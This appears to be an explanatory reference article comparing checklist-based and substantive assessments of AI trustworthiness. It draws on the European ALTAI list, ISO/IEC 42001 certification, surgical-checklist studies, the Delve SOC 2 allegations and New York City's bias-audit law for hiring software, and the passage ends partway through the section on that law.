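# Substantive and Checklist-Based Assessment of AI Trustworthiness

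## What does it mean to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy?

Assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy means finding out whether people have good reason to rely on it for a particular task, such as ranking job applicants, flagging tumours on scans, writing software or answering a bank's customers. The people it affects can rarely examine it themselves, because the software is complicated and changes often, and the company that owns it usually keeps the details private. Governments, companies and researchers have developed many methods for assessing systems on those people's behalf. Some methods check that certain items exist, such as a risk register, a training record or a published statistic. Others require a judgement about whether the evidence supports claims made about the system, and the same system can pass one kind of assessment and fail the other.

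### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The person who relies on something holds the attitude, while the property belongs to whoever or whatever they rely on. An advertising campaign can raise trust in a product without making it more trustworthy. Assessors look for trustworthiness, meaning whatever would justify the trust.

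Trust is usually specific to a task. The political scientist Russell Hardin described it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. People trust a plumber to fix the boiler but would not ask the same plumber to draft a will. Likewise, a language model may be good enough to write letters but not nearly good enough to suggest drug doses, so assessing whether it is trustworthy requires specifying the use.

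In the encyclopedia's terms, trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. A careful assessor can gather excellent evidence and still pass a system that later fails, so an assessment can justify trust but cannot guarantee that it is well-grounded. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls the aim "justified trust".

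Some philosophers would hesitate to speak of trusting a machine. For Annette Baier, the possibility of betrayal separates trust from mere reliance, and a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. This dispute makes little practical difference. A trustworthy person has to be both competent and willing. An assessor can test an AI system's competence directly, but questions of willingness mostly concern the people who build and run it. This is one reason assessors look at companies as well as software.

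### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation tests a model, the trained component at the core of an AI system, by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, uses the term more broadly, to include measuring organisations.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built it or run it. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces AI auditing to accounting, safety engineering and social science. Financial auditors verify a company's accounts. Safety auditors compare what a firm does in practice with what its policies and the law require. Social scientists run audits as field experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested how employers treated applicants, without relying on the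 employers' equal-opportunities policies, by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence in a system, and it includes audits and tests. The UK government divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating. The government's list of assurance techniques also includes risk assessments, mathematical proofs that software meets a specification, and conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets legal or technical requirements. In practice, people use all these terms loosely. Mökander points out that without shared standards for auditing, claims that a system has passed an audit are hard to verify.

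The developer usually assesses the system first. Its staff know the system best and have full access to it, but they work for a company that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A large company may have an internal audit team that is separate from its engineers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders put little trust in such audits, partly because companies rarely share the results.

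Hired outsiders are more credible but tend to have less access to information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, of which specialist third parties make up a fairly small portion. It lists commercial secrecy, haste and fear of exposing a security weakness as reasons clients withhold information from these third parties. Regulators set rules and check that companies follow them, sometimes through intermediaries. European Union member states, for example, designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that examine certain high-risk products. Other auditors work uninvited. Verma and colleagues cite the American newsroom ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and found racial bias in it.

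An assessor must also choose whether to examine the model alone, the product in use (the model together with its interface, its users and their workplace), or the procedures of the organisation behind it. Mökander calls audits of a system's outputs technology-oriented and audits of a company's governance and quality management process-oriented, and complains that researchers on each side seldom talk to the other. A finding about one of these objects does not carry over to another. For example, a model may answer medical questions well in a test but then be used in a hospital product that cuts off its warnings. Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for treating a part, examined in isolation, as if it settled the question about the whole. Developers also adjust their systems constantly, so an audit conclusion that was accurate when written can mislead within weeks.

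### The European definition

Any assessor needs an account of what trustworthiness is, and many have borrowed the one in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. A group of experts advising the European Commission published the guidelines in April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social environment. The guidelines also set out seven requirements that a system should meet.

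| Requirement | What the expert group asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone properly oversees the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results, and a fallback plan for failures |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, and control over the quality of data and access to it |
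| Transparency | Traceable and explainable decisions; users know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, involvement of those with a stake in the system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, including future generations, and care for the environment |
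| Accountability | Clear responsibility for outcomes, systems that auditors can examine, and redress |

These requirements are headings without thresholds. They don't specify, for example, how accurate a system must be. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness alone has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The headings also don't specify how to establish that a requirement is met. The expert group supplied a self-assessment list for this purpose, but an assessor could just as well argue that the system meets each requirement, or run experiments to find out.

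### Checklist and substantive assessment

In a checklist assessment, the verdict depends on whether listed items, such as documents, controls or calculations, are present. In a substantive assessment, the assessor judges whether the evidence supports a claim about a particular system in a particular use, and so can fail a system whose paperwork is complete. One can usually tell which kind an assessment is by asking whether an untrustworthy system could pass with the right documents. If it could, it is a checklist assessment.

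Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking that they can. An auditor could work through a list, checking whether the overseer has been told about the human tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, whether they have been trained on what the system can and cannot do, and whether there is a stop button. A policy document, a certificate and a photograph would be enough to complete the list. The other way is to test overseers on the system for a set period, recording whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when they should, and correct bad decisions without spoiling good ones.

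Polish job centres show how much a checklist assessment can differ from a substantive one. From 2014 a scoring system, far simpler than a modern AI model, used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% were placed in a group to which job centres in practice offered little. Officially the software only advised, and a clerk could accept or refuse each result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 decisions. Mostly they lacked the time to think a decision over, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned it. An auditor with a checklist would have found the override function and passed the system on that item, although in many offices the computer effectively made the decisions.

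A low override rate does not prove much by itself, since the scores might have been right 99 times in 100. The Polish figure is damning because of the reasons the clerks gave. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high rate does not prove good oversight either, and proposes also looking at why reviewers reject outputs, how long they spend, and whether they have the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the useful idea of auditing a sample of the decisions in which the human agreed with the machine, because any rubber-stamped decisions will be among them. An assessor who wants a clearer answer can plant outputs known to be wrong and count how many the overseers catch. A rule that every office must override, say, 5% of results would not work for long, because managers would make sure clerks hit the figure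 and it would become another item on the checklist.

Substantive assessment has drawbacks. Langer and colleagues stress that such studies need people trained in experimental psychology or a related field, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. People's behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 2018 study in which Stevenson found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and later slid back towards their old habits. A checklist is cheaper, and a small firm can complete one and learn from it what is expected. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can justify in hindsight whatever it did. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by using experiments when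 a checklist gives no clear result.

An assessment is checklist-based if a checklist decides the verdict, not merely because the assessor uses one. Safety auditors, for example, use checklists alongside interviews and other methods. Box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a requirement without serving its purpose, is a separate problem that can affect any method. A company could test whether its overseers catch errors, use only absurdly easy ones, and file the flattering result. Mökander reports from safety auditing that box-ticking wastes money and can also create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. Brundage and colleagues worry that their own proposal, which relies heavily on expert judgement, could also become a "checkbox exercise".

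### Contrasts that look similar

Whether an assessment is substantive or checklist-based does not depend on whether the assessor is independent of the developer. An outside body that only confirms that a technical file contains every chapter has carried out a checklist assessment. A developer's own staff are doing substantive work when they spend a month trying to make their system fail and can stop its release if they succeed, even if outsiders doubt their impartiality.

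Both qualitative and quantitative methods can be substantive or checklist-based. The UK government arranges assurance methods along a spectrum, from qualitative ones for uncertain and subjective matters to quantitative ones for what assessors can measure objectively. A rule that requires an employer to calculate and publish a ratio, whatever its value, produces a precise figure but a checklist assessment. An assessor would learn a good deal from interviewing Polish clerks about why they so rarely overruled the computer, even though the interviews would produce no useful figure.

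The law does not always favor checklists either. The European expert group's self-assessment list is voluntary, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is binding, and its wording calls for effective oversight, which certificates alone cannot demonstrate. Regulators may still end up using a checklist to enforce it.

### Two meanings of "case", and three bodies of theory

Engineers use "safety case" or "assurance case" to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough to release. Ethicists and doctors more often use "case" to mean a particular situation, real or imagined, that serves as a basis for judgement, such as a specific patient, job-seeker or refused loan. Some methods of assessing AI build on the first meaning and some on the second. The methods have little in common, so it is clearer to use the longer terms "assurance case"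 and "concrete case".

The methods draw on theories of measurement, engineering and ethics, and even asking whether clerks oversee a scoring system requires all three. Measurement theory contributes the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is taken to measure. A count of overrides is a poor measure of vigilance because the count can be low either when clerks are inattentive or when the system's scores are accurate. Safety engineers contribute the practice of writing out the whole argument. For example, they might argue that overseers will catch dangerous errors because they have the time, training and authority to do so. Each of those reasons needs its own evidence, and a sceptic can challenge any one of them.

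Asking what counts as an error raises ethical questions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the group that got the least help. This may have been unfair, or it may have been an accurate forecast of who would struggle to find work. Even if it was accurate, people could disagree about whether it justified giving them less help. Some ethicists would start from a few general principles, such as equal treatment, and work out what they require of a job centre with too little money, an approach called principlism. Others practise casuistry, and would compare a single mother's situation with specific cases in which nearly everyone agrees on the verdict.

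## What do checklists do well, and how do they become paperwork?

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a questionnaire published in July 2020, came from the same experts as the European definition of trustworthy AI. It turns the definition's seven requirements into questions that a development team answers about its own system. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found that the governance frameworks it examined either drew on the seven requirements or overlapped heavily with them.

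### The questions in the European list

ALTAI has well over a hundred items, counting sub-questions. Suppose a company's team is answering them for software it is building to rank job applicants.

An early question is whether the system could lead its users to rely on it too much. If it could, the team must state whether it has procedures to prevent this. To answer the first part, the team has to picture a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon, and work out whether that recruiter would ever look below the top twenty. The team can answer the second part by citing any procedure, such as a warning on the login screen.

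Under the heading of human oversight, the team reports whether the people supervising the system have been specifically trained to do so, and whether someone can safely stop the system mid-operation. The second question matters a great deal for a factory robot, but ranking software stops when the recruiter closes the window, so the team can answer yes without learning anything.

One question under technical robustness is whether the team has taken measures to ensure that its training data are current, complete, of high quality and representative of the setting in which the system will work. A team that spent a month comparing past applicants with present ones would answer yes, and so would a team whose data policy contains one sentence about representativeness, because both have taken some measures.

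It is harder to give empty answers to the fairness questions. The expert group asks whether the team considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether it consulted the communities affected. A team that knew of only one definition would learn from the question that there are others. Under accountability, the team states whether independent third parties could audit the system.

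The expert group meant ALTAI as a prompt for discussion. The group recommended that lawyers, managers and front-line staff answer alongside the engineers, and it let organisations skip questions or add their own. ALTAI has no pass mark and nobody checks the answers, but it becomes a checklist assessment when a manager or customer accepts the completed form as proof that the system is trustworthy.

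### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company that wants something more official to show customers can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation may leave out any it considers irrelevant if it writes down why.

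A company gets its certificate from a certification body it hires, not from the standards body. The auditors first review the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documented routines. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body, working from samples, found that a management system met the standard within a stated scope. The scope may be the whole company or a single product team, so careful buyers check it first. The certificate does not show that any particular model, such as a vendor's chatbot, is accurate, fair or safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and auditors do not have to test the model. International rules for certification bodies forbid companies to put a management-system mark on a product or use it in any way that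 suggests the product itself has passed.

The certificate can still be substantive evidence about the organisation, because an auditor can refuse it to a company that has a good procedure for impact assessments but has never carried one out. It counts as only one ticked item when assessing a system.

Most experience with such certificates comes from ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, and the results have been mixed. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) cites research on banks in which the standard improved risk management and incident handling and made staff more alert to security. It also cites research in which pressure to stay certified led employees to bypass security measures or exploit gaps to pass audits.

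### The argument for checklists

Checklists remind skilled people of routine steps they might forget. Pilots began using written checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight in 1935 because its experienced crew had not released a lock on the control surfaces. An AI team can likewise test a system thoroughly in English and never think of customers who will write to it in Polish, or blind customers who use screen readers. ALTAI includes a question about accessibility for people with disabilities. It takes seconds to read, and a team that has overlooked accessibility can still address it.

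Even a start-up with five employees can afford to use a checklist, and a shared list also makes it possible to compare companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they disclose facts such as the sources of their training data. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to supply missing information. It fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, which used revised indicators. A company can earn a point by disclosing something discreditable, so the index doesn't measure whether its model is trustworthy. But the index did get companies to publish information they had withheld, and outsiders can use the scores to criticize companies that stop disclosing it.

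The argument I find most often neglected in favour of lists concerns power.

If a rule requires a company to publish a notice, a rejected job applicant can look for the notice and complain if it is missing, whereas a rule requiring "effective" oversight leaves the applicant arguing with the company's experts about what "effective" means. Much the same is true for a regulator with a small staff. In an operating theatre, a checklist gives a junior nurse a set time to speak up before a senior surgeon makes the first cut.

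These advantages depend on the choice of items. A checklist works best when skipping an item does harm and anyone can see whether it has been done, as with giving a patient antibiotics within the past hour. Checking that training data are representative doesn't fit this description because it requires judgement, and someone can tick the box without making that judgement.

### What happened in surgery

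Surgeons have tested checklists far more thoroughly than AI developers have. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, divided into three stages that the team goes through aloud. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and someone confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles.

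Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Amman, Auckland, Ifakara in Tanzania, London, Manila, New Delhi, Seattle and Toronto. They followed one group of non-cardiac surgery patients before each hospital introduced the checklist and another group afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

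Health authorities in many countries then promoted the list or made it compulsory. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how consistently they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used the province's health records to compare three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. The rates barely changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

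| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries, taking part in a pilot | 101 hospitals in Ontario, under a provincial mandate |
| Design | Before and after, no comparison group | Before and after, no comparison group |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
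| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

One explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the list without carrying it out. The hospitals' very high compliance figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial accompanying the study that ticking the boxes achieves nothing. Complications fall, he argued, when teams perform the actions on the list, which takes training, local adaptation and time. This explanation is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating theatres, so their data can neither confirm nor refute it.

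The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement made that year would look like an effect of the list, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues found that teams carried out all six basic safety steps for 34% of patients before the list and 57% afterwards, a real gain but a surprisingly modest one to have halved the death rate. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer places, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer places, which Ontario's hospitals resemble, it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be chance.

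Ontario also had less room to improve, because its records included many minor operations in which patients rarely die. The study's margin of error runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but not a halving of the odds.

Later studies suggest that the list does help when hospitals introduce it with care. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied 14 South Carolina hospitals that had completed a voluntary checklist programme. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in those hospitals and rose slightly in the state's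 other hospitals. The Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence, because hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may well be better run in other ways.

Researchers could have this argument because hospitals record deaths. A company that completes a fairness checklist seldom learns how many applicants it wrongly rejected, so it cannot tell from the results whether its staff are filling in the checklist without doing the checks.

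### What AI practitioners wanted from a list

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) drafted and revised a checklist on AI fairness with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, the kind of people who would have to use such a list. They describe the work in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*.

Many of the practitioners described fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few committed individuals. They often had to press colleagues for time that nobody had set aside, which did some harm to their own standing. If the whole company adopted a checklist, they could point to it and say that the team had to discuss who might be harmed before building the product, without seeming to push a personal cause. The checklist would help them as the weaker party, just as it helps the nurse in the operating theatre.

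They wanted the checklist to fit the way their teams already worked, with prompts at the stages where a team could still change course. The resulting checklist covers a product from the first idea to maintenance after launch. They also wanted to be able to adapt it to different products, since a speech recogniser and a credit model fail people in different ways, and they wanted its items to start discussions.

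Practitioners feared a list of yes-or-no questions that a team would rush through just before launch. Some worried that colleagues would treat fairness as a technical matter to be settled once and then forgotten. They also doubted that any list would stay in use at a company whose managers rewarded only speed. Madaio and colleagues recorded what practitioners expected but did not test whether teams that used the list built fairer systems.

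### The tools on offer

In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2025 the catalogue listed 938 tools, including software, training materials, and procedures such as checklists and template policies. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with security, environmental impact or explaining individual decisions, and training materials were the rarest type. Papademas and colleagues suggest that people have built the tools that were easiest to make or most in demand.

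Twenty-four of the entries were trust marks, labels that a system or company can earn by meeting set criteria. Most apply to testing and operation, after the developers have built the system. Few cover planning or data collection, where the practitioners in the Madaio study wanted help. Papademas and colleagues warn that checking so late encourages a box-ticking attitude, because by then a fault in the data may cost too much to fix. They relied on the OECD's own labels, and counting tools does not measure whether anyone uses them or whether they work.

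An earlier review gives some reason to doubt that they do. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, examined 392 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and kept 34 that proposed usable or at least relevant methods. The largest group consisted of high-level proposals that nobody had tested or worked out in detail. Questionnaires were the most comprehensive but took a long time, and companies often could not answer questions about data from outside suppliers. Automated tools gave consistent results, but only for qualities that people already knew how to measure, chiefly fairness.

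The review also weakens the argument that checklists make evaluations comparable. Criteria differed from one evaluation to the next, even within similar industries using similar methods. Scores from different questionnaires can't be compared, so this benefit depends on many organisations agreeing to use the same list.

### How checking turns into paperwork

The process usually begins with a sensible substitution. Nobody can observe "effective oversight" directly, so the person drafting a checklist includes something visible that tends to go with it, such as a training certificate. At first the certificate works fairly well, because the companies that train their staff are mostly the ones that care about oversight. Once certificates bring rewards, companies that do not care about oversight get them too, by the quickest route, and a certificate no longer distinguishes them from the companies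 that do. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, most of them at technology companies, who described how checklists become paperwork. Staff bonuses could depend on the company obtaining a certification. Interviewees said this made it possible and profitable to do the bare minimum, or even to lie. Checks dealt largely with whether documents existed and much less with their quality. Some auditors talked to the client before recording their official findings, which gave the company a chance to influence them. Two of the 15 spoke of financial pressure on auditors to sign off, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith.

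The group was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and much of what they described concerned security certificates. Several complained that auditors had too much discretion over which documents were good enough, and they considered a vague checklist worse than a strict one. Two wanted certifications that someone could validate with numbers.

A second shift concerns what auditors look at. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An outside auditor cannot sit through every lesson or re-examine every patient, so it is far more practical to examine the organisation's own system for checking its quality. Power called this the control of control. The organisation then has to produce records that an auditor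 can follow. Sometimes a separate office produces them while everyone else carries on as before. In other places the need for records changes the work itself, and teachers or doctors spend their time on whatever can be recorded.

Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 take this approach openly. An old joke among quality managers is that a factory making concrete life jackets could be certified, so long as every jacket met the documented specification. The joke is a little unfair to the AI standard, which requires companies to consider how their systems affect people. But the auditor checks that the company has considered these effects, which it can do badly. Power's book offers an interpretation based on examples and does not measure how often audits go wrong in this way. Its argument also wouldn't justify giving up on controls, since an organisation with no system for catching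 its own mistakes is hardly safer.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how the outward forms of compliance can come to define what a law requires. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do, so they set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed good faith, whether or not they changed who got hired. Over time, personnel managers and lawyers came to treat the structures as compliance itself. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly followed them, accepting the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, and it can happen without anyone involved being cynical.

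Some of the structures did work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Where employers made a particular person or committee responsible for diversity, more women and Black employees became managers. Diversity training had little effect. A checklist containing both measures would have given employers a point for each.

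AI companies have been accused of a more deliberate practice called ethics washing, which means proclaiming ethical principles to look responsible without changing what they do. The accusation arose over the voluntary guidelines of the late 2010s, which were easy to endorse. Papademas and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had sat on the expert group for the European guidelines, called even those "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". A checklist can be a remedy because it replaces a statement of principle with something a company either did or did not do. But a company can also use the checklist as more convincing publicity.

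Checklists can become paperwork when buyers don't read the reports they request. A large company that purchases software may ask hundreds of suppliers for proof of good security, and its purchasing department needs a document from each before it can approve the contract. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, everyone tends to relax and move on once the supplier has handed over its report. If nobody reads the report, a thorough audit earns the supplier no more than a poor one, which is cheaper and faster.

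### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, was accused of turning this into a business. It promised to use AI to get companies through security and privacy audits in days. Several of its customers were AI companies, but the audits covered how they protected data, not their AI systems. The main product at issue was the SOC 2 report, in which independent accountants give their opinion on a company's security controls. American technology companies need one to sell to most large customers.

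In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author whose employer had been a Delve customer, alleged that Delve gave its customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked. By this account, the audit firms simply signed. The author also described how their own employer became "compliant" after bargaining the price down from $15,000 to $6,000. A public page listing the employer's security measures was ready before anyone had done any work, and it included a data-recovery exercise that the employer never carried out. For its risk assessment, the employer accepted ten default risks. It also knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them.

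The other evidence was a leak. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, written for the business magazine Inc., that in December 2025 Delve's customers received an email with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak at the time but told customers that their reports were still valid. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers found that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical.

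Delve denies the allegations. Sherry reports that in a reply on 20 March, Delve argued that reports overlap because most compliance platforms use a common set of controls, that its templates were only starting points, and that customers were responsible for finalising their own material. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or use one from its network of independent, accredited firms. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

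Delve's point about templates is fair up to a point, since two honest auditors checking the same control at two companies may well describe it in the same words. Identical findings are harder to explain, because hundreds of companies would not normally have the same successes and failures. Even so, one would need the auditors' working papers to tell whether they did the tests. One customer, the dictation company Wispr Flow, announced that an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation". That fits the accusation that customers adopted policies they did not follow, but it does not prove that Delve fabricated anything. The accuser remains anonymous, and Sherry notes speculation about a link to a competitor.

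The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and several customers moved to rivals. Delve offered customers free repeat audits by independent accountants and free security tests. Neither Inc. nor The Tech reports a ruling by any court or regulator, and the law firm Jackson Lewis still called the claims allegations in May, in *The Delve Scandal* (2026). Meanwhile, the customers carry much of the risk. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points out that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

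In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the criteria for SOC 2, proposed revising them to make reports more relevant, usable and valuable (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Earlier in October, the AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks these systems and agents pose.

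## What happened when New York required bias audits of hiring software?

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that forbids employers to screen job applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. It was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law prescribes a calculation and requires employers to publish the result, so outsiders have been able to study the method and how companies used it. The law is probably the best-documented trial of a checklist assessment of AI.

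### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. Before using one, an employer needs a bias audit less than a year old. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

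The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product that its customers can rely on, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that the tool has been audited. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

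The employer decides whether the law covers its software. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including the staff's. Two companies can license the same program and have different duties if one tells its recruiters to give interviews more weight. An employer whose recruiters almost always follow the software, as the Polish clerks did, could still sincerely declare it exempt, and a rejected applicant would have no way to check.

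### The impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the software advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rate is 200/1,000 = 0.20 for men and 120/800 = 0.15 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and then for combinations such as Asian women or Black men.

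American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as the women's 0.75, as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, but a ratio below 0.8 invites a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In its published guidance, the City of New York states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer that reports a ratio of 0.75, or 0.10, has complied once it posts the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, passes complaints of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

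The city's own rules include a made-up example of a compliant audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit". These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Share with a high score | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| White women | 20 | 40% | 0.53 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

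In this example, comparing by sex alone gives women a ratio of 0.82, which looks acceptable. The combined categories show much larger gaps, and requiring them was a good decision. But under this law, an employer with these results could post the table and keep using the tool.

A program that picked applicants at random would select about the same share of every group. With enough applicants, its ratios would all be close to 1, so it would do very well in a bias audit despite being useless for hiring. A low ratio may also have a legitimate explanation, such as a nursing licence that fewer applicants in one group hold. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the one lasting question about any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment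 Opportunity Commission, the federal agency behind the four-fifths rule. An auditor can complete every calculation that Local Law 144 requires without checking whether the software measures what the job requires.

Ratios for small groups also vary widely by chance. In another of the city's examples, a résumé screener advances 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do among 2,571 applicants. The exemption is statistically sensible, but it means that the results often omit the smallest minorities.

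### Scores and pooled data

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates what share of each group scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share in the highest-scoring group.

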